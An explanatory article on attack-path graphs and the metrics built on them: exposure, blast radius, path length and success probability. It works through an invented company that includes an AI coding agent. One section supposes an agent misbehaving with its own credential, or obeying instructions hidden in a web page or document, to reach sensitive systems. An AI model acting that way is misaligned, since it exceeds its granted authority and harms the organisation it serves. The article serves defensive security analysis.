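# Blast-radius and exposure metrics: measuring how much authority a credential can reach

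## Attack-path graphs and the authority a credential can reach

An attack-path graph is a map of an organisation's accounts, computers and data. An arrow, or edge, runs from one item to another when whoever controls the first can access or take control of the second. Security teams use these graphs to calculate blast-radius and exposure metrics, which estimate how much harm could follow from the takeover of one account and how many accounts could lead an intruder to the systems on which everything else depends. Most of the graphs in use describe office networks, with their staff accounts and Windows machines. An AI agent's account can be included too, and the same metrics then estimate the worst that could happen through it.

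### Permissions, and what a list of them leaves out

A principal is an identity that can authenticate (prove to a system which identity it is) and hold permissions. SpecterOps' *BloodHound Glossary*, which defines terms for a widely used tool that draws these graphs, includes users, computers, virtual machines and programs' service accounts among principals. An AI agent that works in other systems also needs a principal. Its agent credential is the token, key or identity under which those systems authorise its actions. A permission grants access, for instance to read a database or reset a password, and a principal may hold it directly or through a group or role.

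Auditors review permissions as a list, checking who has access to what and whether they still need it. SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) calls the same information in graph form an "access graph", with users linked to groups, groups to roles and roles to resources. If a user belongs to the database administrators' group and that group administers a server, the path from the user in the access graph ends at the server. But an attacker who has taken over the user's account may find other people's credentials on the server, each of which gives further access.

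SpecterOps describes client networks in which every ordinary user was a local administrator on every workstation, in some cases for years. Nobody noticed, because the users never exercised the right. An attacker who took over one of their accounts used it within moments to collect credentials from machine after machine. SpecterOps sells software for finding such paths and doesn't say how many networks were affected, so its account is evidence that users can hold authority they don't use, but doesn't establish how common this is.

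A second case from the same report concerns VMware's ESXi, software that runs many virtual machines on one physical host. Until a fix in 2024, an ESXi host that had joined a company's directory gave full administrative rights to any group named "ESX Admins", even if the company had never set one up. Anyone who could create groups in the directory could therefore create that one, join it and take over the hosts. A reviewer checking the list of the hosts' administrators would not have seen the problem.

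Lists also tend to be too coarse. In Active Directory, the Microsoft service that most large companies use to manage accounts and computers, write access to a single attribute of someone's account can be enough to register a new login key and sign in as that person without the password. Access reviews that use broad permission categories miss a right this narrow. An attack-path graph is meant to capture reachable authority, which is everything a principal can come to control or affect by following edges, beyond its own permissions.

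### Two everyday edges

An administrator who signs in to a shared computer and leaves the session open exposes her account to anyone who controls that computer. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) explains why, using Kerberos, a common login protocol. When Alice enters her password, her computer exchanges it for a ticket, which it stores so that it doesn't have to ask her again. Each time she uses another machine, her computer presents the stored ticket to a central server and receives a second ticket, valid only for that machine. An intruder who controls the computer can use the stored ticket to obtain tickets in Alice's name for every machine she administers. This is not a flaw in Kerberos, because single sign-on works by entrusting the computer with the user's authority. The open session creates an edge from the shared computer to the administrator's account, even though no one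 has granted a new permission.

The edge means that an intruder might be able to obtain the credential from the computer. According to SpecterOps, the intruder needs administrative rights on the computer, and even then the credential may no longer be in its memory. Sessions also end, so Dunagan and colleagues ignored the time of each login and assumed that people sign in again to the same machines, which they call a worst-case assumption. Any count made on such a graph depends on that assumption.

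The other common edge comes from software development. Many companies have a build account that automatically fetches, compiles and tests the code in a repository. A developer who can change the repository may have no permissions on the build account or the systems it uses. But the build account runs the developer's code with its own permissions, so a few added lines can make it read a password and send it elsewhere. The first of Microsoft's security laws gives the general rule that if someone persuades you to run his program on your computer, the computer is no longer yours.

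A developer who can only read the repository cannot control what the build account does, and neither can one whose changes don't run until a colleague approves them. A graph whose edges are labeled only "has access" would still connect both developers to the build account, overstating what they can reach. So the analyst has to check, at each connection, that the access gained in one step is the access required for the next.

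### Chains of control and the clean source principle

Single edges matter less than the chains they form. Shamir (2024), in *The Security Principle Every Attacker Needs to Follow*, treats control as transitive. If a workstation controls an administrator's account through an open session, and that account administers a server, then the workstation controls the server. Shamir adds that some steps have several prerequisites. If an account requires two login factors, an attacker must control both, so an edge from either factor alone overstates what the attacker can reach. BloodHound handles some of these cases with what SpecterOps calls composite edges, which appear only if a principal holds all the permissions a technique needs. Attacks that combine permissions from two different accounts are still hard to represent, because an edge starts from a single node.

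Shamir defines an attack path as a chain of control relationships that violates the clean source principle at least once. Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* states this principle as a requirement that all security dependencies be as trustworthy as the object they protect. Anything that controls an object is one of its dependencies. The administrator's rights over the server are intended and satisfy the principle. The session on an ordinary workstation violates it, because people read email and browse the web on that workstation, so it deserves less trust than the account exposed on it.

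The principle can reveal risks in arrangements that look safe. Many companies make administrators connect through a jump host, an intermediate machine between the office network and the servers. Shamir points out that the workstation used to open the connection can control the session, and through it the server, whatever protections the jump host has. Trustworthiness is a judgement, so no tool can collect it from a directory. Shamir also reports frequent pushback against the definition. In practice, organisations make this judgement in advance by sorting assets into tiers.

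### Tier zero

Tier zero is the set of assets that give whoever controls them control of the whole environment. On a Windows network, it includes the domain controllers (the servers that run Active Directory) and the accounts that administer them. In cloud systems, it includes the administrators of the identity provider, the service that verifies users' logins. Microsoft notes that privileged roles in Entra ID, its identity provider, can modify credentials and authentication policies, and a person who can do that can log in as any user.

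*Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) describes the tier model that Microsoft recommended for Active Directory. Servers and business applications, along with their administrators, sit below tier zero, and ordinary users and workstations sit below them. Principals may control lower tiers but not higher ones, and nobody may expose a higher tier's credentials on a lower tier's machine. The administrator on the shared computer breaks the second rule. Microsoft has since replaced the model with a broader one, but the term "tier zero" is still used.

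The boundary of tier zero is not fully settled. In UT Austin's *Permission Tier Model*, which the university adapted from Microsoft's guidance, tier zero includes everything with "direct or indirect" administrative control of the directory. Taken literally, this would include every account with a path to a domain controller, so the number of accounts outside tier zero with such a path would be zero by definition. Analysts therefore have to decide which accounts belong in tier zero by their intended role, and teams that decide differently will get different figures from the same network.

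### Counting upstream and counting downstream

A finished graph can be used to measure both exposure and blast radius. An asset's exposure is the number or share of principals with at least one path to it, found by following the edges backwards from the asset, which is usually tier zero. A credential's blast radius is the set, count or weighted sum of everything it can reach, found by following the edges forwards from the credential. Exposure helps in deciding which server to protect, and blast radius helps in deciding what to grant a new agent. A high value for one implies nothing about the other. For example, half the company may be able to reach an account that has no paths to anything else.

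SpecterOps' glossary calls the same pair exposure and impact, and its impact figure is a count of principals. That is a narrow measure for agents because it can leave out what a thief wants most. A database of customer records, for example, isn't counted because it authenticates to nothing and has no outgoing edges.

Much of this work descends from *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998), in which Phillips and Swiler proposed to analyse either the risks to one asset or all the possible consequences of one successful attack. Each node in their graph was a stage of an attack, combining a machine, a level of access and the changes the attacker had made so far, and each edge had a probability of success or a measure of the effort required. They acknowledged a similar "privilege graph" that Dacier and colleagues had developed independently. In 2009 Dunagan and colleagues,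 working mostly at Microsoft Research, simplified the nodes to machines, accounts and security groups. They coined the term "identity snowball attack" for an attack in which an intruder uses the logins found on one machine to take over others, then repeats the process there, and they measured the danger in one very large organisation. In April 2015 John Lambert of Microsoft summarised the idea in a much-repeated line, which Robbins quotes in *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack*: "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs." Andy Robbins, Rohan Vazarkar and Will Schroeder released BloodHound, a free tool that draws the graph from a live Active Directory, at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2016. In *Finding Our Path*, they credit the 2009 paper as prior work. *BloodHound Graph Design* (Robbins, 2016) lists three sorts of edge: local administrative rights, group memberships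 and logon sessions. The tool now also accepts data from cloud directories and from developer platforms such as GitHub, so a code repository can appear on the same graph as the accounts that use it.

### A stolen agent credential and an agent that misbehaves

Access graphs, SpecterOps writes, are "predicated on a well-behaved actor". With an AI agent that assumption can fail in two quite different ways.

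Someone who steals the agent's credential can use it from another machine with other software. The agent's instructions, output filters and human-approval steps don't constrain the thief unless the receiving systems enforce the same limits. But the thief has to learn the environment and may set off an alarm by connecting from an unfamiliar place. The thief also loses access when the token expires or the company revokes it, unless they have already used it to gain longer-lasting access.

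An agent may also misbehave with its own credential because of a fault in its training, a misreading of its task or a malicious instruction hidden in a document. There is no theft to detect, the agent connects from the expected machine at the expected hours, and it may already be familiar with the systems it can reach. The controls in its own software still apply as long as they work. But the agent may find things on its machine that a thief with a copied token would not have, such as another user's open session or a key in a file. The analysis of a misbehaving agent should therefore start from both the credential and the machine.

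An attack-path graph gives a thief and an errant agent the same blast radius if both start from the agent's principal alone. The blast radius measures what the permissions allow. How far either would actually get depends on skill, time and detection, which an unweighted graph leaves out. On platforms where the agent acts under the identity of the person instructing it, the starting point is that person's identity instead.

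### A small example

An invented company with twelve principals and five resources is small enough to compute on by hand. The principals are eight employees (E1 to E8), a coding agent (A), a build account (B), an operations administrator (O), and an identity administrator (T), who is the only member of tier zero. The resources are a code repository (R), a ticket system (K), a customer database (D), a secrets vault (V), and the backups (S). The database, vault, and backups are sensitive.

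| From | To | What the edge stands for |
|---|---|---|
| E1, E2, E3, E4, E5, E6 | A | Each of the six can instruct the agent, which acts under its own credential |
| A | R | The agent can change the code |
| A | K | The agent can read and update tickets |
| R | B | The build account runs the repository's code |
| B | V | The build account can read secrets from the vault |
| B | D | The build account can use the customer database |
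| V | O | The vault holds the operations administrator's key |
| O | T | The operations administrator can take control of the identity administrator's account |
| O | S | The operations administrator manages the backups |
| E7 | O | E7 can reset the operations administrator's password |

E8 has no edge in either direction. The account surely has a mailbox and a calendar, but nothing that the graph records.

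The agent's own permissions cover only the repository and the tickets, neither of which is sensitive, so a reviewer who saw the list would probably approve it. The repository and the vault are resources rather than principals, but each has an outgoing edge because its contents (code that another account runs, a key that another account uses) give control of a principal. The edges from E1 through E6 also rest on the worst-case assumption that the agent will do whatever any of the six tells it, within the limits of its credential.

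The table leaves out the edges T has as identity administrator, which affects every calculation on this graph. T could reset any password in the company, and therefore has an edge to every other principal and a path through them to every resource. If the table included those edges, any credential that reached T would reach everything, and the differences between the routes to T would disappear from the downstream counts.

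## Counting who can reach tier zero and what a credential can reach

When the asset is tier zero, the exposure percentage is the share of principals outside it that have a path to it.

To calculate blast radius as a weighted sum, an analyst gives each node v a weight w(v), which stands for the harm its loss would do. For a credential s, the analyst then adds up the weights of everything in Reach(s), the set of nodes that s can reach:

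B(s) = Σ w(v), over all v in Reach(s)

If every node has a weight of 1, the sum equals the plain count. If sensitive resources have a weight of 1 and everything else has 0, it equals the number of sensitive resources within reach. Some scores proposed for AI agents' delegated credentials take the same form.

### One search in each direction

To find a blast radius, a program puts the starting credential on a list. It then repeatedly takes a node off the list, follows each of its outgoing edges, and adds any node it has not already added, until the list is empty. It processes each node and follows each edge at most once, so its running time is linear in the size of the graph.

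Measuring exposure uses the same procedure with the edges reversed, starting from all the tier-zero assets at once. One backward search finds every principal that can reach tier zero. Ranking all the credentials by blast radius takes more computation because each credential needs its own forward search.

In the example company, the backward search from the identity administrator (T) first finds the operations administrator (O). From there it finds the vault (V) and E7, then the build account (B), the repository (R), the coding agent (A), and finally E1 through E6. All of the 11 principals outside tier zero except E8 can therefore reach T, an exposure of 10 out of 11, or 91%.

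The forward search from the agent finds R and the ticket system (K), then B, then V and the customer database (D), then O, and finally T and the backups (S). The agent's two direct permissions cover nothing sensitive, but the agent can reach eight nodes in total, including all three sensitive resources.

For a weighted sum, suppose the company gives T a weight of 20, the database 10, the backups 5, the vault 2 and everything else 0. The table compares the results for each starting credential.

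| Starting credential | Nodes reached | Principals reached | Sensitive resources reached | Weighted sum | Nodes reached if T's own edges are included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of E1 to E6 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 37 | 16 |
| A | 8 | 3 | 3 | 37 | 16 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 37 | 16 |
| E7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 25 | 16 |
| O | 2 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 16 |
| E8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The set of reachable nodes is worth keeping as well as the score, because scores for different credentials can't be added together. The agent reaches eight nodes and E7 reaches three, but someone who stole both credentials would still reach only eight, because the agent can already reach everything E7 can.

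### What BloodHound reports

BloodHound Enterprise, the paid version of the tool, reports exposure and impact (its term for blast radius) for its findings. A finding is a particular attack path, or a weakness in a particular account, that the software flags for repair. SpecterOps expresses each figure as both a count and a percentage. It excludes principals in the protected group or a more privileged one from exposure, so the denominator in the example is 11 rather than 12.

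SpecterOps has changed its definition of impact. In earlier documentation, it counted "principals/objects", which could make the agent's impact eight, whereas counting only principals gives three. Anyone comparing an old report with a new one needs to know which definition each used.

Kohler (2022), in *3 Foundational Pillars for Attack Path Management*, argues for measuring exposure because the danger of a faulty permission depends on how many people can get to whoever holds it. In Kohler's invented example, a help-desk worker named Riley sets up a server and, as its creator, owns it. The company later turns the server into a domain controller, which gives Riley control over a tier-zero machine. A scanner that lists faulty settings would report only a minor problem, one user with one excessive right. But Riley's help-desk colleagues and the system administrators can all change Riley's password,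 and Riley has just run a script that logged in to every workstation under Riley's name. Most of the organisation can therefore take over the domain controller through Riley's account. Kohler is SpecterOps' chief product officer and is promoting its software, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

Findings about a single account have an impact figure but no exposure figure because, as SpecterOps explains, the weakness lies in the account itself and not in its connections to other principals. For example, an outsider who can guess an account's password doesn't need to take over another account first.

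An agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page has a similar weakness. The page's author may have no account at the company, and so no principal in the graph. The company's exposure would then remain 10 of 11 no matter how easy the agent was to fool. The agent's blast radius is still useful, because it is measured from the agent regardless of how the attacker gained influence over it.

A developer who writes an extension to connect a new platform to BloodHound helps decide which nodes count as principals. Under SpecterOps' *Definition Schema*, the developer lists the kinds of node that the metrics should treat this way. The sample for Okta, a login service, lists users, applications and API integrations. If the developer of an extension for an agent platform left agents off the list, the metrics would not count them. In the example, exposure would change only from 10 of 11 to 9 of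 10, so nobody would notice the omission from the percentage.

The developer also decides which kinds of edge are traversable, meaning that an attacker who controls the start of the edge can control its end well enough to continue from there. The metrics include only traversable edges, and the setting applies to every edge of a given kind. If an extension has only one kind of edge for the right to change a repository, it therefore can't distinguish repositories that require a colleague's approval from those that don't.

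### Idle accounts and the denominator

Suppose the company creates 100 accounts for seasonal staff before they start work, and none has a path to anything. Exposure falls from 10 of 11 principals (91%) to 10 of 111 (9%), even though the same ten can still reach T by the same paths.

This affects which problems a security team fixes first. SpecterOps bases the severity of an attack path on the percentage of users and computers that can abuse it. A path is critical at 95% or more, high from 80% to 94%, moderate from 40% to 79%, and low below 40%. If the idle accounts count as users, the severity in the example drops from high to low.

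The percentage can also rise when nothing has become more dangerous. If the company deletes E8, exposure rises to 10 of 10 and the severity becomes critical. If it instead removes E7's right to reset the operations administrator's password, it closes a real route to tier zero, but exposure only falls to 9 of 11 (82%) and the severity stays high. A team judged on this percentage would have a reason to keep unused accounts.

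Companies that give each AI agent its own identity will run into the same problem. Adding a thousand agents with no route to tier zero would sharply lower the percentage, even if the company did nothing about the one agent that has a route.

Kohler calls exposure metrics "unambiguous". That is a fair description of the count, once people agree on the graph and on tier zero, but not of the percentage. The easiest remedy is to report both, since the count stayed at ten when the idle accounts were added. For comparisons over time, an analyst can fix the denominator, for example to the accounts that existed at the start of the year.

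Another option is to count only recently active accounts. SpecterOps uses a similar filter for a different metric, the share of computers from which its software has collected data. That metric includes only enabled computers with a login in the past 14 days. But a dormant account with a path to tier zero is still useful to an attacker, so a team that filters out inactive accounts should list the ones with paths separately.

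### When most credentials reach everything

Once the graph includes T's own edges, any credential that reaches T reaches all 16 other nodes. Ten credentials then have the same blast radius, and only E8's differs (last column of the table).

Weighting the nodes doesn't solve this. Every credential that reaches T also reaches every weighted node, so all ten have a weighted sum of 37. If most accounts on a network have a path to tier zero, blast radius can separate them from the accounts without one, but it cannot rank them.

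Leaving out T's edges breaks the tie but produces an odd order. By number of nodes, E1 through E6 have the largest blast radius and the operations administrator has the smallest except for E8, even though the operations administrator is one step from controlling the whole company. The six employees score higher only because their paths to that control are longer, and each node along the way adds to their count.

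Weights do help here, because nodes that matter only because they lead to other nodes can have a weight of zero. The six employees, the agent and the build account then each score 37, while E7 and the operations administrator each score 25. The difference of 12 comes from the database and the vault, which the operations administrator can reach only through T.

The weights are a matter of judgement and easy to get wrong. A sum lets many small losses outweigh a large one, so 11 trivial files with a weight of 1 each would count for more than the customer database. A sum can also count the same harm twice. Much of the vault's value lies in what its secrets unlock, and the graph already represents one secret as an edge to the operations administrator. The vault's own weight should therefore cover only the secrets without an edge.

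It is more informative to stop each search at tier zero and report both whether the credential reaches tier zero and what it can reach without passing through it. The coding agent can reach tier zero, and it can also reach all three sensitive resources without passing through tier zero. Protecting the identity administrator's account would therefore not be enough, because the agent could still get to the customer database. To rank the ten credentials more finely, the company would have to consider how difficult each route is, which a count of reachable nodes does not measure.

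### Moving the boundary of tier zero

*Getting Started with BHE* (Davis, 2025), a guide for BloodHound Enterprise customers, shows how much the choice of tier-zero assets can change the figures. In its example, tier zero at first contains only the Domain Admins group. Four findings lead directly into it, and nine principals outside it have a path to it. The team then classifies another group, Group A, as tier zero too, without changing any permissions. The number of findings doubles to eight because the software now reports the five principals with rights over Group A. Exposure falls from nine to eight because Group A is no longer outside tier zero.

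Davis does not consider a rise or fall in findings good or bad in itself, because a more accurate definition can cause either. The software's default definition of tier zero is incomplete. It includes the domain controllers and the main administrator groups, but customers have to add password managers that can change the passwords of tier-zero accounts and the special workstations that administrators use.

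The example company could put the coding agent in tier zero because it can already reach T. Exposure would be 9 of 10, almost the same percentage as before. But the number of edges leading into tier zero from outside would rise from one to seven, because each of the six employees who can instruct the agent would now control a tier-zero asset. The focus of the recommended repair would also shift from the operations administrator's control over T to who may instruct the agent. The agent's own path to T would look acceptable, since both ends would be in the same tier. Finding such a path is therefore not a sufficient reason to put an agent in tier zero.

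Tier zero also leaves out assets that a company may care about just as much. In 2025, SpecterOps added privilege zones, which let customers draw a boundary around patient records, code repositories or payment systems and look for paths that cross it. A zone around the example's customer database would have an exposure of 8 of 11 (73%), counting the six employees, the agent and the build account. That figure assumes the search doesn't continue through T. If it does, everything that can reach T can also reach the database, and the zone's exposure rises to 91%, the same as tier zero's.

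### Steps that need two things at once

A search that follows one edge at a time is accurate only if each edge is sufficient by itself. DCSync, a common attack on Active Directory, is an exception because it requires two rights. Domain controllers keep their copies of the directory up to date by requesting changes from one another. In a DCSync attack, an intruder sends the same kind of request and receives the password data of every account in the domain. One right lets the intruder request changes, and the other extends the request to secret data. An edge for each right would overstate what a principal with only one of them can do, and leaving out both edges would miss the principals that have both rights.

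After collecting the data, BloodHound adds composite edges, including DCSync, in a step that SpecterOps calls post-processing. The ordinary search can then use the DCSync edge like any other. An attacker who picks up DCSync's requirements in different places is harder to model.

Changing the example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the operations administrator protected the key in the vault with a passphrase, the passphrase is in an old ticket, and E8 can now read tickets. To take over the operations administrator's account with the key, an attacker now needs access to both the vault and the ticket system. E7 can still get into the account by resetting the password.

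If the analyst draws one edge from the vault to the operations administrator and another from the ticket system, all 11 principals outside tier zero appear to reach T. If the analyst draws neither, only E7 and the operations administrator do. The correct count is nine, which adds the agent and the six employees who instruct it. The agent can collect both halves because it can read tickets and can reach the vault through the build account, and the employees can collect them through the agent. The build account is excluded because it can't read tickets, and E8 is excluded because it can't open the vault.

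A forward search gives the correct result if the program keeps a count of the missing requirements for each step that has several, and takes the step only when the count reaches zero. The search still takes linear time. A backward search no longer works, because arriving at both the vault and the ticket system does not establish that the same attacker can reach both. The program has to run a forward search from each principal instead.

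Checking combinations of accounts takes more work than checking single accounts. In the modified example, the build account alone reaches the vault and the database, and E8 alone reaches the ticket system. Together they also reach the operations administrator, T and the backups, which neither can reach alone. The 11 principals form 55 pairs and 165 groups of three, and these numbers grow quickly in a large company. Combinations matter for AI agents whenever several work together or one attacker can influence more than one, because the group's blast radius can be larger than everything its members could reach separately.

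### What an algorithm can decide

Attack-path graphs are easy to search because they leave out much of how permissions change. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied the general problem in *Protection in Operating Systems*. They represented a computer system as a matrix with a row for each subject (such as a running program), a column for each object (such as a file) and the subject's rights to the object in each cell. A command checks for certain rights, possibly several at once, and then changes the matrix by adding or deleting rights or by creating or destroying subjects and objects. The safety problem is to determine whether a subject can ever obtain a particular right it doesn't already have.

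Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question correctly for every such system. They showed that the matrix can simulate any computer program so that a right leaks exactly when the program reaches a certain state. An algorithm that decided safety for every such system would therefore also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Harrison and colleagues stressed that the result doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular system is safe, or from finding an algorithm for a whole class of systems. They gave one for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they admitted that these were "not terribly realistic". The main result of 1976 still stands, but Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the proof of how hard this restricted problem is. The proof had wrongly assumed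 that deleting and destroying things could be ignored.

The take-grant model makes the problem manageable by fixing the rules. It represents a system as a graph in which a subject with a "take" right over a node can acquire any right that node holds, and a subject with a "grant" right can pass its own rights on. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) showed that a program can decide safety in this model in linear time. If every node is a subject, the answer depends largely on whether a chain of take and grant rights, pointing in either direction, connects the parties, because the model assumes that everyone may cooperate. The tradeoff is that the model can't express many ordinary restrictions, such as a right to take some permissions from an account but not others.

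Most attack-graph tools simplify differently, by assuming that attackers never lose anything they have gained. Each step then needs to succeed only once, so a search over n accounts and resources ends after at most n gains, even if some steps have several requirements. Real attackers do sometimes lose access. If E7 resets the operations administrator's password, for instance, the administrator will probably notice at the next login and take the account back. Ignoring such losses usually overstates what an attacker can reach, which is the safer error when estimating the worst case.

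A fixed graph can also understate reach. In the VMware case, the "ESX Admins" group might not exist until the attacker created it, so a graph of existing accounts and groups would not have contained it. To include this path, the analyst would have had to know about the trick and draw an edge in advance from everyone who could create groups. The same problem arises with an agent that can create accounts, keys or other agents.

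Rights that exist only briefly are another gap. In one example from the 1976 paper, a command gives a subject the right to read a file through someone else's access, then immediately removes that right. The matrix is the same before and after, but the subject could read the file in between. A snapshot of a company's permissions can miss an agent's short-lived tokens in the same way, unless the graph also records the agent's right to request them.

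### Scores built on permissions alone

Some products score accounts without following paths. The best known was Microsoft's Permission Creep Index, which covered the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Microsoft's *View key statistics and data about your authorization system*, the index combined a user's unused high-risk permissions, such as the ability to delete data, with the number of resources the user could access. Scores ran from 0 to 100, and 68 or above was high.

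The coding agent in the example would probably score low on such an index, because it has only two permissions, it uses both, and each covers a single resource. The score would not reflect that the build account runs the agent's code. An employee with dozens of forgotten rights to delete test data could score high without having a path to anything important.

The index did show whether anyone uses a permission, which a reachability count does not. This is useful for repairs, because a company can usually remove an unused permission without disrupting anyone's work. A company can combine the two measurements, using paths to find the dangerous permissions and usage records to find the ones nobody would miss.

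Microsoft has withdrawn the index. In April 2025 it stopped selling Entra Permissions Management, the product that calculated the index, to most new customers. Dadzie (2025), in *Important change announcement*, promised then that the index would remain available in Defender for Cloud. Microsoft retired Entra Permissions Management on November 1, 2025, and announced a month later that it would also remove the index from Defender for Cloud. The removal took effect on February 2, 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Defender for Cloud features*.

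The replacement recommends removing roles that an identity hasn't used for 90 days, rather than producing a single score. On Amazon's platform, this check excludes the identities of serverless programs and other computing resources. Many automated agents run under such identities, so their unused roles may go unreported. Microsoft also offers attack path analysis in Defender for Cloud, which can show, for example, how an attacker who controls an overprivileged program's identity could reach a sensitive database.

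## Path length, number of paths and probability of success

The operations administrator in the example can take over the identity administrator in one step, while the six employees who instruct the coding agent need six steps. Path length is the simplest measure of this difference. A path visits no node twice, and its length is the number of edges it contains. An analyst can average the shortest path lengths of all exposed principals to get a single figure for a whole company.

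Each exposed principal in the example has exactly one path to the identity administrator (T). The operations administrator (O) is one edge away, E7 is two, the build account (B) three, the agent (A) five, and E1 through E6 six each. The lengths add up to 47, so the mean path length over the ten principals is 4.7.

### Why a longer path might be harder

BloodHound shows the shortest path to the most powerful accounts. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Ward and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual justification, that an attacker who makes fewer hops is less likely to fail or be detected. Each hop also takes time. SpecterOps suggests adding an account's distance from tier zero to any security alert about it, so analysts can deal with the most dangerous alerts first.

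This reasoning assumes that edges are about equally hard to cross, but some take no effort. For example, a member of a group already has the group's rights. In the example company, the path from the agent to the build account has two edges but requires only one action, because the build account runs the changed code automatically. If the analyst had drawn the repository and the build account as one node, the path would be one edge shorter but no easier to attack.

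An attacker also has to know the graph to choose the shortest path. In *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche objected that an intruder would need everyone's privileges to draw the graph, and would then have no need for it. They collected their data in 1995 and 1996, long before BloodHound. Guo and colleagues point out that attackers used to rely on experience and rules of thumb, and that BloodHound made it much easier to search for attack paths.

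How hard a hop is also depends on the attacker. In a simulated attack on a well-defended client, SpecterOps' consultants used AI to write their control software in Perl, a language none of them actively uses, and evaded the client's defenses. This is one anecdote from a company that sells such tests, but it suggests that a lack of skill may slow attackers less than it used to. For an automated attacker, a long chain may also be only slightly harder than a short one. If the agent itself misbehaves, its first hop is a change to the repository, which is part of its ordinary work, so the hop is unlikely to fail or raise an alarm.

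Idika and Bhargava, in *Extending Attack Graph-Based Security Metrics and Aggregating Their Application*, defend counting steps as a lower bound on the attacker's effort, because an attacker who needs three exploits must carry out all three, however easy each one is. They prefer this to adding up difficulty scores, because the scores only rank weaknesses and their sum has no clear meaning. The bound holds if every step needs a separate action, but it's weak, since five easy steps can take less time than one hard step.

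### Averages that move the wrong way

If the company takes away the agent's right to change the repository, the agent and the six employees lose their only path to T, and exposure falls from ten principals to three. The remaining three are one, two and three edges from T, so the mean distance falls from 4.7 to 2.0. Anyone who used the mean as a security score would wrongly conclude that the company had become easier to attack, because removing the longest paths lowers the mean.

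It is safer to report how many principals are within a given distance, because removing an edge can never increase that number. In the example, three principals are within three edges of T before and after the change, while the number within six edges falls from ten to three.

Idika and Bhargava discuss a different mean, which averages the lengths of all paths rather than only each principal's shortest path. They point out that it can rise when an attacker gains a roundabout new route. For instance, if E7 could also instruct the agent, E7 would have a six-edge path as well as the two-edge one. The mean length of E7's paths would double from two to four, although E7 could still reach T in two steps.

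The length of the shortest path has the opposite weakness, because it hardly ever changes. Idika and Bhargava compare two invented networks that both have a shortest path of one step, even though the attacker has seven one-step paths to the target in the first network and only one in the second, where the rest are longer. The example company's shortest path is also one step, because of the operations administrator, and would stay that length whatever the company did about the agent.

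Ortalo and colleagues observed the same thing on a real Unix network with about 700 users and more than a hundred workstations. They drew a graph every day for 13 months and tracked the paths from an ordinary account to two targets, the root account and the administrators' group. The shortest path, defined as the one estimated to take the least effort, changed only three times, once for root and twice for the administrators' group. Meanwhile, users kept opening new paths. One user let everyone edit a file that ran whenever he logged in, so anyone could have planted a malicious program there.

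### Counting the paths

The number of paths is more sensitive. Suppose the agent gets the right to change a second repository, whose code the build account also runs. The agent now has two paths to T, and so does each of the six employees. The company's total rises from 10 paths to 17, although nobody can reach anything important that they couldn't reach before.

| Version of the graph | Exposed principals | Mean shortest path | Number of paths | Mean length of all paths | Mean length divided by number of paths |
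|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 4.7 | 10 | 4.7 | 0.47 |
| Agent can't change the repository | 3 | 2.0 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| Agent can change a second repository | 10 | 4.7 | 17 | 5.2 | 0.30 |

The last column shows Idika and Bhargava's proposed correction, in which a higher value means a safer network. It moves in the right direction in both cases, but it falls by about a third when the company adds the second repository, so it is also very sensitive to duplicate routes.

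Duplicate nodes multiply the number of paths. If an attacker could choose between two equivalent nodes at each of ten points along a path, that path would count as 1,024 paths. Large path counts are therefore hard to interpret, because a few duplicates are enough to produce them.

SpecterOps illustrates this growth in its 2025 report with cities connected by roads. It counts 6 paths among three cities, 24 among four and 120 among five, and concludes that the number of paths in a strongly connected graph, where every node can reach every other, is the factorial of the number of nodes. By that formula, a graph with ten nodes has 3,628,800 paths.

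The formula does not hold for every strongly connected graph. It counts the orders in which a traveler could visit all the cities, and every order is a possible route only if a road joins every pair. If the roads form a one-way ring, the graph is still strongly connected, but each city has only one path to each of the others. A ring of n cities therefore has n(n − 1) paths, or 90 for ten cities.

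Even when a road joins every pair of cities, the factorial undercounts the paths because it leaves out trips that skip some cities. Three fully connected cities have 12 paths, 6 direct and 6 through the third city. Path counts can grow very quickly, but how quickly depends on the edges as well as the number of accounts. SpecterOps says its software counts only paths from less privileged identities to critical ones, a different quantity from the one in the illustration.

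Researchers disagree about whether a metric as sensitive as the path count is useful. On the Unix network, Ortalo and colleagues found that the path count often changed when their other measures barely moved, and sometimes barely changed when the others moved a lot. They judged it less reliable than their estimates of an attacker's effort. Idika and Bhargava consider the sensitivity an advantage for monitoring, because it reveals small changes that don't alter the shortest path's length.

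The Unix data partly supports both views. In November 1995, the number of paths to both targets jumped because an important startup file had the wrong permissions, which opened a route through nearly every user's account. An alarm based on the path count would have caught this, but it would also have gone off for many trivial changes. A sudden jump is therefore worth investigating, though the count is a poor measure of network security. Some tools also use path counts to rank individual edges for repair.

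### When a step can fail

If an analyst can estimate each edge's probability of success and the edges are independent, the probability of completing a path is the product of those estimates. With a probability of 0.5 for every edge, the operations administrator reaches T with probability 0.5, E7 with 0.25, the build account with 0.125, the agent with 0.031 and each of the six employees with 0.016. This ranking matches the one by path length because every edge has the same probability.

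If edges differ in their probability of success, the shortest path may not be the most likely to succeed. Suppose again that E7 can instruct the agent. Suppose also that resetting the operations administrator's password works one time in ten, because the administrator usually notices, and that every other step succeeds with probability 0.9. E7's two-edge path, which includes the reset, then succeeds with probability 0.09, while the six-edge path through the agent succeeds with probability 0.53.

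Guo and colleagues find the path most likely to succeed by giving each edge a length of −ln(p), where p is the edge's probability of success. Adding these lengths is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the smallest total length has the highest probability of success. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, can find it. For E7, the six-edge path is more likely to succeed than the two-edge path because its total length is 0.63, compared with 2.41.

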